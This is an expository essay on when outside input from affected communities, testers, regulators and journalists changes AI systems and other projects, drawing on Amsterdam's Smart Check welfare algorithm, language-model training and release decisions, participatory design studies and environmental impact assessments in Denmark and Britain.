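# When outside input changes AI systems: the evidence from each stage of development

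## Development stages and what counts as a changed decision

External input to the development of artificial intelligence (AI) means findings, objections and preferences from people who neither work for a system's developer nor answer to its management. They include communities affected by a system's decisions, regulators, journalists, academics and specialist testers. Their input can take the form of consultation, an impact assessment or red-teaming. An impact assessment is a structured prediction of a project's effects, meant to inform a decision about it. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developers can fix the faults. Audits and press investigations usually come after the system is in use.

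The timing of outside input matters because each decision developers make narrows the ones after it. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) divides these decisions into design, development and deployment stages, but notes that the stages often blend into each other. It also places some questions before design, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. Because the boundaries blur, it is safer to define a stage by the decisions still open in it.

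### A public-sector prediction system

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model for screening welfare applications. The city later gave journalists its code, internal documents and test results, so the project's decisions are unusually easy to follow. The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the Pulitzer Center's companion article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

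Officials first settled the model's purpose. They wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those they investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than human caseworkers. The model would take over the initial review of applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, has asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply.

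Next, the city chose its target variable, the quantity that a model learns to predict. It settled on "investigation worthiness" and took its examples from past investigations, although it admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation. A poor choice is hard to fix later, because accuracy is from then on measured against the label as if it were the truth. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) lists an inappropriate target variable among the possible sources of unfairness in deployed models, and says that discussion of goals and risks with stakeholders should begin before anyone looks at data.

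The choice of target determined the training data, which consisted of about 3,400 past investigations. From these, the model learned to score applicants on 15 characteristics. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the real population. The city also had to define fairness, and chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. On that measure the original model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, wrongly flagging 17.7 percent of them against 13.7 percent of Dutch applicants. If the city had instead compared the share of flags that were wrong, Dutch applicants would have been the disadvantaged group, at 39.6 percent against 33.3 percent.

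The threshold was much easier to change. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators, and anyone with access to the system could have changed that number in a moment. When the city ran a pilot on live applications in 2023, the model flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports judged that a higher threshold would easily have solved this. The bias was harder to fix. Before the pilot, the city had reweighted its training data so that the model would wrongly flag migrants less often, but in the pilot the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023, and Smart Check never went into regular use.

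### A large language model

Developers of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, finalize their decisions on a different schedule. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents one development pipeline in detail. Each stage of training starts from a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from the previous stage.

Data and pretraining come first. The team's largest model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of text, code and scientific writing. Because this stage uses most of the computing power, the team made its key decisions in advance, using small experiments. For instance, it chose the mix of data by predicting how well a full-sized model would score after training on it. An outsider who first sees the model as a finished checkpoint therefore arrives after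 both the experiments and the choice of data. The team did update the mix after roughly 7 trillion tokens, but this affected only the remaining training.

Mid-training then added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, with longer documents and examples of the model acting as an agent. The order of such steps can matter. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a smaller model, cites research in which introducing long worked examples of reasoning early produced gains that later fine-tuning did not recover. Because that result concerns capability, it does not prove that late training cannot remove a harmful tendency, but it is evidence that postponing some choices about data can leave a model less capable.

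Post-training, which refines the model's behaviour, took 13.3 days for the largest K2-Horizon model. The team trained separate specialists in five areas, such as search and tool use, merged them in a few minutes, and used further examples to fill the remaining gaps. The team ran evaluations throughout, but its outline of the process puts the safety check at the end, alongside work to make the model run efficiently.

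After training a model, its developer can still decide which safeguards to use (protections around the model or trained into it) and how to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the AI company Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 adds a layer that sends risky questions about biology or hacking to a weaker model. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic explained that a large increase in capabilities had led it to withhold the model from general release and give it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Neither step required a new model. A later section explains why changing the model itself takes far more resources.

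### How deep a change goes

Outsiders can influence very different decisions at any of these points. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) offer a question for telling the cases apart: "What is on the table?" Their paper, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, draws on 80 research papers on participatory AI and interviews with 12 of the papers' authors. Most projects consulted people on implementation details but did not give them power over the main design decisions. Depth of change similarly means how basic the changed decision is.

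The deepest change is to the decision whether to build a system at all. In 2019 Axon, which makes body cameras for police, followed its outside ethics board's recommendation not to add face matching to them, Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* reported. Withdrawing a system already in use also belongs at this level because it reopens the same question. Such changes are not always permanent. By December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton were testing Axon cameras that could detect the faces of about 7,000 people on a watch list, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald.

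The next stage is core design, which covers the target, data, inputs and training. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop several variables from Smart Check and to exclude age. This changed the model, but only modestly, because its purpose and target stayed the same.

A change to safeguards alters what a model will do, and for whom, without changing its purpose or basic design. If an outside tester found a way around Fable 5's handover of risky questions and Anthropic closed it, that would be a safeguard change. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that external adversarial testing took place before release, but her statement alone does not link any safeguard to a tester's finding. Release terms cover who gets access, when and on what conditions, such as the restriction of Mythos Preview to certain partners.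 The company said it based that restriction on its own assessment of the model, so the example illustrates a release decision but does not show outside influence.

In the weakest cases, outside input changes only the documentation. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low and added that tests by METR, an outside evaluation group, had produced consistent findings. This second opinion has some value to readers, but it did not change the model.

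### The Collingridge dilemma and the conditions for influence

The standard account of why timing matters comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, Collingridge argued, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about the consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are clear, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge also put this more briefly, in a passage that begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

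Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but too much else depended on the car for it to be easily changed. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the argument as a formal dilemma and objects that most technologies fall somewhere between the extremes of ignorance and rigidity. Later sections discuss this objection and others. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, much of which is practical advice on keeping options open and making mistakes easy to correct.

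For outsiders, though, the ability to change a system is really two things. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, separates knowledge from the capacity to control, and includes legal, political and managerial capacity in the latter. A developer may be perfectly able to alter a system and have no reason to listen to the people asking. So three conditions matter:

- information, or what people can know about a system's effects at a given stage;
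- room to change, or how cheaply the developer can still alter the decision;
- leverage, or the ability of those giving input to impose a cost on a developer who ignores it.

They work roughly like numbers multiplied together. If any one of them is close to zero, the influence is too, however large the others are.

Early input tends to fail because there is too little information to support it. A developer who has not yet chosen the data can change course easily, but can also dismiss an objection as speculation, sometimes fairly. Late input can draw on measurable harm, but it tends to fail because the decision that produced the harm was made several stages earlier and is now hard to change. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018) describes the same pattern in government systems, where many ethical issues surface only after developers have built earlier choices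 into the system. Safeguards, thresholds and release terms stay open longest, so late findings are likely to change those and leave the core design alone.

Someone can know that a system harms people without knowing which decision caused the harm. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) asked 37 students with some training in machine learning to trace harms to their sources. Many struggled. One team blamed a child-welfare model's bias against Black families on its having only three racial categories, though so few categories would not plausibly cause the disparity. If people with a technical background find this hard, a community group that can describe the harm precisely may still not know which change to ask for.

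People who give input can lack leverage at any stage. In March 2022 the Participation Council told Amsterdam to discontinue Smart Check, arguing that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Its concern had a recent precedent. The year before, the Dutch government had fallen over a scandal involving an algorithm for child-care benefits, in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The pilot was more than a year away, so there was ample time to change the plan. The city went ahead anyway, because the Participation Council could advise but not stop it. The elected city council had more power, but its members heard of the project only in March 2023, the month set for the start of the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the city council rather than asking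 it to vote.

Outside testers who lack leverage can also be denied the access they need to produce findings of their own before a model's release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Why influence is hard to measure

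Outside input changed a decision if the decision would have gone differently without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. With Smart Check, Amsterdam did what the Participation Council had asked, but 20 months later and after the city's own tests had gone badly. Groot Wassink explained that a pilot with so much bias would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised the decision. The council's earlier objections may have added to that worry, but the bad results might well have been enough to change the decision by themselves.

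Even the order of events can be uncertain. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam discontinued a biased welfare algorithm in 2023 after Lighthouse Reports exposed it. Yet *rotterdam risk score*, a web page about the same investigation, gives the years of use as 2017 to 2021. Both could be right if the city suspended the system in 2021 and formally discontinued it in 2023. But an article from 2023 cannot have caused a halt in 2021, so a list of successful investigations that relied on the first account would probably overstate what the reporting achieved.

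Developers revise their systems all the time, so a revision that follows a complaint may have happened without it. In 2020 the American lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to an investigation of racial discrimination in Upstart's lending model. The investigators found a less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate alternative. Their search took so long, Black and colleagues note, that Upstart had updated its model before they finished. Someone comparing only the models before and after the investigation could easily credit the change to the investigation by mistake.

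Much of the evidence also comes from the developers. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an item about the Amsterdam project, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. This is accurate but incomplete, because the council's main input was that the city should stop. Developers can also give outsiders too little credit. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, presented the 2019 pause as the company's own refusal ("we said no"), whereas press accounts gave the ethics board a central role. The survey by Delgado and colleagues has a milder form of the same weakness, since it relies on what project teams published and said in interviews. Accounts from the people who gave the input would help check the developers' versions, but most projects have no such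 accounts.

The hardest cases to count are the projects that someone talked a developer out of. The city registered Smart Check shortly before the pilot, so it has an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*, with the status "out of use". If officials had dropped the idea after their first meeting with the Participation Council in 2021, that entry would not exist, and journalists would probably not have covered the project either. Early input that stops a project tends to leave no record, so late and shallow changes look more typical than they are, by an amount that nobody can estimate.

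## What design-stage consultation with affected people has changed

Most evidence about early consultation comes from projects that went ahead, because projects that outsiders stop at the idea stage seldom leave a record. Delgado and colleagues surveyed such projects and counted what participants could influence. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, and the proceedings of leading AI conferences for papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. They kept 80 papers, on subjects ranging from education to content moderation.

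### What participants could influence

All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, for instance the way a system explained its outputs. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Eight projects, not necessarily the same ones, took their views on the model itself, such as its input features, decision threshold or objective function (the formula that defines a good result during training).

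No project in the survey let participants rule out AI, partly because of how the researchers chose the papers. If a community had talked a team out of using AI, the team would have had no AI design to publish. The low numbers for purpose and model design are harder to explain this way, since a team whose participants had reshaped its model would have had good reason to write about it. However, the survey draws heavily on computing conferences, and Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed projects reported in journals or by policy institutes.

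Most of the participation was also brief. Sixty-eight projects asked people for their preferences or values, through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those did so only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Only three projects involved community members from start to finish, and none asked participants early on how the consultation should work.

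The 12 authors who gave interviews mostly blamed a lack of time and money, along with targets set by senior managers. Often they could discuss how an organisation would use AI but not whether it should. One admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was still better than nothing. Some teams used substitutes for the people they wanted to hear from. Teachers played children in one education project, and trained actors played patients in a project on a health-counselling bot. A good substitute may describe a problem accurately but has much less reason than the people affected to refuse the system altogether.

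### Two meanings of "early"

*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a commentary on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's policy site, OECD.AI, argues that participation is concentrated in the early stages and fades after launch. This seems to contradict the findings above, because Delgado and colleagues found that participation mostly happened after a project's purpose was settled, which sounds late.

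The two claims can both be right because they use different starting points. The OECD.AI author uses "early" to cover design, data collection and model development, or roughly everything before launch. Delgado and colleagues looked within that period and found that the decision about what to build usually came before the consultation. The typical consultation therefore falls between that decision and the launch, and participants miss the decisions made before and after it.

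The commentary's review of 80 projects appears to be the one by Delgado and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their numbers. The commentary also draws on its author's fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, where the question of who governs a system after the design phase came up repeatedly. The author writes that even highly participatory processes often end at launch, leaving control with whoever built or commissioned the system.

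Companies seem to consult later still. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed staff at commercial AI labs for its discussion paper *Going public* (2023). The paper reports that labs usually sought quick feedback on an existing product or research decision, well after they had defined the problem.

### A food charity's matching algorithm

In a few projects, participants did influence the model itself. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers decided where each donation went, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and distribute food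 more fairly.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) involved the people affected after that decision had been made but while the design was still open. The main question was how to balance need against distance, which no calculation can settle. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, while sending it to the nearest organisation favoured wealthier areas, where many donors are.

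The researchers recruited 23 participants, counting one couple as a single participant. They were donors, volunteers, staff of recipient organisations and the charity's own staff. Over a year, 15 of them completed all the individual sessions. Each began by looking at pairs of possible recipients and choosing which should get a donation. From these choices, software estimated how much the participant cared about each feature, such as distance or the local poverty rate. It then scored a possible recipient *x* as

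*U*(*x*) = *β* · *x*,

where *x* is the list of the recipient's features and *β* is the list of weights that the software had learned for that participant. In other words, it multiplied each feature by its weight and added up the results. Participants could also write scoring rules by hand. When they compared the two versions, ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

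For each donation, every personal model ranked all the possible recipients. The software combined these rankings using a voting method called the Borda count, in which each ranking gives a recipient one point for every recipient below it. A human dispatcher then saw the twelve organisations with the highest total scores and made the final choice.

Participants also helped decide whose votes should count most. *WeBuildAI* reports that, on average, they gave 46 percent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Nearly all gave the staff the largest share, because the staff knew the whole operation.

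This changed the core design. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed them more equitably than the dispatchers had, without a loss of efficiency. The team also built the tool into the software that the charity used to manage its contacts. But participants tried the tool on a researcher's laptop, and the test on past donations does not show that dispatchers came to rely on it. *Current Projects*, a page from a research lab at UT Austin, describes efforts to scale up the framework, which is not evidence of everyday use either.

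The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them, and that earlier interviews suggested they knew little about how donations reached them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. This was practical, but it left out the people with the most at stake in how need was weighed against distance. Delgado and colleagues quote an anonymous researcher on a resource-allocation system, possibly this one, who regretted leaving out the people it was meant to benefit. The researcher said the team had started with those it could easily contact.

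A personal model used as a voter also has to be retrained when its owner's opinions change, or it will keep voting according to the old ones. Several participants changed their views as they worked through the comparisons, and people may keep changing their minds afterwards.

### Public input into language models

Consulting people about a general-purpose chatbot is different, because almost anyone might use it or be affected by it. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge and revise its own answers against a written list of principles. The company originally chose those principles without public input, then worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what would happen if the public supplied them.

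*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own. The organisers used the votes to select statements, then grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, a process that *C3AI* (2025) also outlines. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on these principles and compared it with one trained on the company's own. Because the public's input came in post-training, it could not affect the data from which the model had learned language.

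The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the comparison model and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues that this result points towards a more democratic way of aligning AI, although choosing principles by vote also means that the majority rules. The comparison is good evidence that public principles need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that participants got the behaviour they voted for. According to *C3AI*, nobody had investigated by 2025 how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

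When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. This was a small change compared with the full list of principles the public had produced, and the experimental model itself did not become Anthropic's main product.

For its collective alignment project, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond to difficult requests. It compared their answers with its existing Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. The participants largely agreed with the document, and where they did not, OpenAI considered revisions and adopted some. Because the company uses the Model Spec to guide its commercial models, public input can reach products more directly this way than through a separate experimental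 model. However, the revisions alone do not show how much the models' behaviour changed.

In both projects, the company kept control of how public opinion shaped the model. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles after the public voted on statements. At OpenAI, the public disagreed with parts of a text, and the company decided which disagreements mattered. Some editing is unavoidable because a thousand people cannot draft a training document together, but it gives the editors a great deal of influence over what is presented as the public's request.

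### Smart Check from the first meeting to the end

The Amsterdam welfare project described in the previous section is a harder test, because the people consulted wanted the system stopped. City staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in autumn 2021, about two years after they began designing it. They explained its purpose, its data and their analysis of bias. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told journalists for an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

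Their formal advice of March 2022 raised three main objections, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. They considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of possible fraud, and the development team responded by removing variables. They thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, and the team responded by taking more care to show that it was using data responsibly. They also objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control, which the team could not have settled by adjusting the model.

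The Participation Council rejected the project, but the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and felt there was "too much emotion" in the group.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate, had been informally reviewing the city's AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan for Smart Check in February 2023. He wrote to officials that reweighting the training data might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave migrant women, for example, worse off. Correcting for that, he argued, could put a smaller group at a disadvantage, and so on. The city went ahead with the pilot in April.

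The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and a human also reviewed each one. The accounts of the results conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

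The journalists' account has firmer support. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that city officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the combined results, whereas the city platform's summary gives no figures. The tests also supported de Zwart's general warning by showing that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not checked. But both accounts agree that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate, which mattered most for the decision.

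De Koning and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to stop, because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Rutger Groot Wassink ended the pilot later that month. The elected city council endorsed the decision in April 2024, when the Participation Council no longer existed.

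The pilot was probably the decisive input. The Participation Council had objected for well over a year and de Zwart for several months, but neither had stopped the project. Then, in 2023, the pilot gave the city results from real applications. The results ended the project because the city had in effect made fairness a condition of continuing, although the project team saw them as a reason to keep testing. Staff had known since the first bias tests in 2022 that they would lose the project if they could not correct the model.

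The objectors may have made that condition harder to relax. Lighthouse Reports describes growing political pressure before the project ended, and de Zwart's advice arrived only weeks before the decision, so his influence can't be separated from that of the welfare recipients or the politicians. The Participation Council clearly deserves credit for the variables the team removed, and perhaps some for the shutdown.

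The system was still unfair to welfare recipients after the city stopped the algorithm. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates had wanted the city to address different problems, including benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and officials' distrust of claimants.

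### The case for starting early

Smart Check is also a good argument for listening sooner. The Participation Council opposed the pilot more than a year before it began, partly because the system might discriminate. By its own rough estimate, the city spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the city had stopped in March 2022, it would have saved some of that money, and some applicants would not have been wrongly flagged.

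The Participation Council did not foresee exactly what would go wrong, and the bias reversed between the first tests and the pilot. Its members knew enough to doubt the project, but they could not have supplied the measurements that eventually ended it, and in 2022 an official could truthfully have said there was no proof.

The stronger argument for early participation is that some design questions can't be settled by measurement. Lee and colleagues give the example of Boston, where policymakers and developers used an algorithm to choose school start times that would reduce racial disparities. The community pushed back, and the city never adopted the plan, because its designers had overlooked values and constraints that mattered to the people it would affect. This could have happened even if the plan had perfectly met the designers' own definition of fairness. Families could have explained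 those constraints before anyone wrote the software, when taking them into account would have taken little work.

Consulting a community late can also damage the relationship that consultation depends on. One company employee told the Ada Lovelace Institute how bad it looks when a firm releases a product that hurts a community and then rushes to ask that community to help fix it. For the community, this amounts to unpaid work repairing a product it never asked for.

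### Who sets the agenda

Starting early does not help much if the organisers have already decided what people may discuss. The Pittsburgh food charity and Amsterdam consulted people at a similar point, after choosing an algorithm and before using it. They differed mainly in which decisions they were willing to hand over. The charity's participants set the central weights in the model, while Amsterdam's could get variables removed but could not get the project cancelled.

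The comparison is imperfect. The Pittsburgh participants generally liked the charity and shared its aims, so nobody tested what would have happened if they had rejected the algorithm. A welfare investigation also threatens people's income, unlike a misdirected food delivery. Even so, timing cannot explain why one group gained so much more control than the other.

A larger consultation does not necessarily have a wider agenda either. In 2022 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together several thousand people from more than 30 countries. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that they discussed policies on bullying and harassment across Meta's services, but not changes to particular AI systems such as the newsfeed algorithm. One adviser to the project suggested that Meta could have given participants more power to decide.

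Timing still limits what organisers can offer. The people who voted on Anthropic's principles could not have changed the model's original training data without a new and expensive training run, even if the company had been willing. Consulting people early keeps deeper decisions open, but organisers choose whether to share them. Early consultation therefore seems necessary for most inexpensive changes to purpose or core design, but far from sufficient.

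Consultation can be harmful if the organisers use it to legitimise a decision they have already made. A participation expert told the Ada Lovelace Institute about meetings where those in charge treated the expert's mere presence as approval. Delgado and colleagues argue that some participation is not always better than none, because a token exercise can replace a more serious one.

The lab interviews help explain why companies keep the agenda narrow. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine people in commercial labs and three outside experts between spring 2022 and the following winter. They named 19 participatory methods in total, but labs used few of them and had no consistent standards. Consultation was the most common method, and it sometimes involved no members of the public. One interviewee described bringing in specialists under non-disclosure agreements, with the company owning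 whatever they worked on together.

Often, staff who wanted to do more had little influence themselves. They worked apart from the product teams, which had deadlines to meet. As one practitioner put it, "The public doesn't meaningfully participate", and neither did the company's own researchers, who could only make vague recommendations or consult with product teams. In such a company, a well-run consultation could produce clear findings that never reached anyone with the authority to act on them.

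Fear of criticism was another obstacle. Some practitioners worried so much about exploiting communities that they wondered whether they should consult them at all. Others feared that they would be attacked if they experimented publicly, whereas nobody would notice if they did nothing. Companies therefore had little reason to publish what they had tried, which made it harder for others to learn from it.

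These interviews took place before the Anthropic and OpenAI projects, and consultation has since become more common. According to the OECD.AI commentary, every major AI lab now conducts some form of it. But one difficulty the interviewees raised remains. A medical device has an intended use that patients and doctors can discuss, but a general-purpose model does not, so it is hard to say who is affected or what to ask them. Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with this by asking people how a model should behave. This gave participants something concrete to judge, but the companies still decided what to build and whether to build it.

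## Environmental impact assessment: when projects change

The organisations in the previous section could largely decide whom to consult and when, but builders of motorways, airports and large pig farms usually cannot. In many countries they must complete an environmental impact assessment, which officials and the public can examine before anyone grants permission. The United States introduced the requirement in its National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. By 2004 more than 100 countries had adopted the practice, according to *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004). Researchers have used the files from these assessments to work out whether and when developers changed their plans.

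### The procedure and where outsiders come in

The procedure starts with screening, in which an authority decides whether a project needs a full assessment. In England some kinds of project, such as motorways and nuclear power stations, always need one. Others need one only if their nature, size or location makes significant effects likely. The next step, scoping, determines what the assessment should cover. The developer or its consultants then write a report called an environmental statement, and the public comments on it. Finally, the authority reaches its own conclusion about the effects and decides whether to grant consent and on what terms. Very few projects go through all of this. The Office for Environmental Protection, England's environmental watchdog, notes that local authorities received 395,624 planning applications in the year to March 2023, of which 332 involved an environmental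 statement.

Other countries arrange the steps differently. US federal agencies publish a draft statement, collect comments and then publish a final one. Denmark, which has some of the most detailed evidence on timing, held one round of public comment before the authority drafted the report and another on the draft.

Outsiders can therefore intervene at several points. Officials may talk to a developer before it applies, and they have a formal role from screening onwards. Neighbours and environmental groups mostly get involved during public comment, when there is already a design. Consent is a gate, meaning a point that a project cannot pass without an approval, a completed review or a met condition. Officials who control a gate have leverage that Amsterdam's Participation Council never had. But an authority can still approve a project when the assessment predicts serious harm.

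### Danish projects before and after the application

In *Udbyttet af VVM* (2003), an evaluation for the Danish environment ministry, Christensen, Elsborg and colleagues examined 36 projects that had gone through a full assessment. They read the files and interviewed county officials, developers and the developers' consultants. They could establish what happened before the application in only 33 cases, so the totals below differ.

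| Type of project | Changed before application | Changed after application | Changed considerably or radically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, ports and other infrastructure | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Livestock farms | 6 of 11 | 9 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Industry and similar | 3 of 11 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 17 of 33 | 31 of 36 | 6 of 36 |

About half the projects changed before the application and 86 percent changed after it. Only three did not change at either point, but most changes were small. Typically, a farmer moved a slurry tank or stopped spreading manure on fields next to a vulnerable wetland. One county official guessed that the process made projects 10 or 20 percent better.

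In Denmark the application came early in the procedure, so these figures may not favour late input as much as they seem to. The county's final decision came an average of 22 and a half months after the application, and most of the environmental analysis took place in that time. Officials told the researchers that the most important changes came while they were working on the report. By then they had heard the public's first objections, but nobody had committed to a finished document.

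The expansion of Billund airport shows how much could change in that period. In November 1995 the airport applied to build a second, parallel runway. In the first round of public comment, in 1996, people objected that the new flight paths would bring noise to densely populated areas. County politicians still preferred the second runway, but they reversed their decision after staff studied the noise in more detail for the report. The airport would keep its one runway, aircraft would turn 30 degrees away from the town of Billund, and the noisiest planes could not fly at night. The new plan saved 350 million kroner. People complained about noise again in the second round of comment, in 1998, but the plan did not change significantly.

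The residents' objection prompted the closer study of noise, so they deserve some of the credit. But what they asked for also turned out to be much cheaper for the airport. Their win was not permanent, because the counties reserved land for a second runway in case a later generation wanted one.

Radical changes could also come late. The developers of an underground gas store near Tønder changed their drilling method so much after the second round that the authorities held a third. The store was not built during the period studied, because the authorities chose a double undersea pipeline instead. Late in the process for a ring road at Odense, someone proposed running the road below ground level where it crossed the railway, to protect the landscape. Politicians chose this version although it cost 10 million kroner more. All three projects were still being planned, so no construction had to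 be undone.

Christensen and colleagues recorded 725 comments and suggestions about the 36 projects, 619 of them from the two rounds of public comment. They traced 67 changes to these comments, most of which came through the public rounds. A dozen neighbours may complain about the same junction and one new route may satisfy them all, so these figures don't show that developers ignored nine comments out of ten. The public also raised wider concerns than one might expect from people living next to a building site, with wildlife, plants and landscape prominent in the first round.

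Some of the largest effects do not appear in the tally. One municipality planned to build a central sewage works but dropped the idea after the first round of comment, partly because of local protests, and decided to expand its existing plants instead. The sample includes only the assessment of one of those expansions, which changed slightly, with some extra planting and measures against smells. The tally therefore counts these small changes but leaves out the original project, which the public had helped to stop.

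In other cases the procedure had little chance of changing anything. The state had already assessed a stretch of road between Ølholm and Uldum when the county had to assess it again. The county wrote in its consultation paper that it did not expect the new procedure to change the project. This road was the only one of the five road schemes in the sample whose route did not change.

### When British projects changed

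Wood and Jones (1997), in *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions*, studied 40 British planning decisions by reading the documents and interviewing planners, developers and consultants. They divided the projects by whether the design changed before or after the developer published the environmental statement. Cashmore and colleagues give the results as follows:

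- 31 percent changed only before publication;
- 16 percent changed only after it;
- 21 percent changed "before or after", which probably means at both points, because the other categories already cover one or the other;
- 32 percent did not change.

In total, 68 percent of the projects changed at some point. Of these, 46 percent (31 ÷ 68) changed only before publication and 24 percent (16 ÷ 68) only after it. If the ambiguous group changed at both points, 76 percent of the projects that changed did so at least partly before the public could read the statement, and just over half did so at least partly afterwards.

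This result seems to be the reverse of the Danish one, in which only two projects changed before the application and not again, largely because of where the researchers divided early changes from late ones. British developers usually submit the statement with their planning application, when they have largely finished the design. Danish developers applied first, and the county then produced the report over many months. If a road's route moved 200 metres during the assessment, the change would count as early in Britain and late in Denmark. The two studies agree better when changes are divided by whether the report was finished, because much of the change in both countries happened before then.

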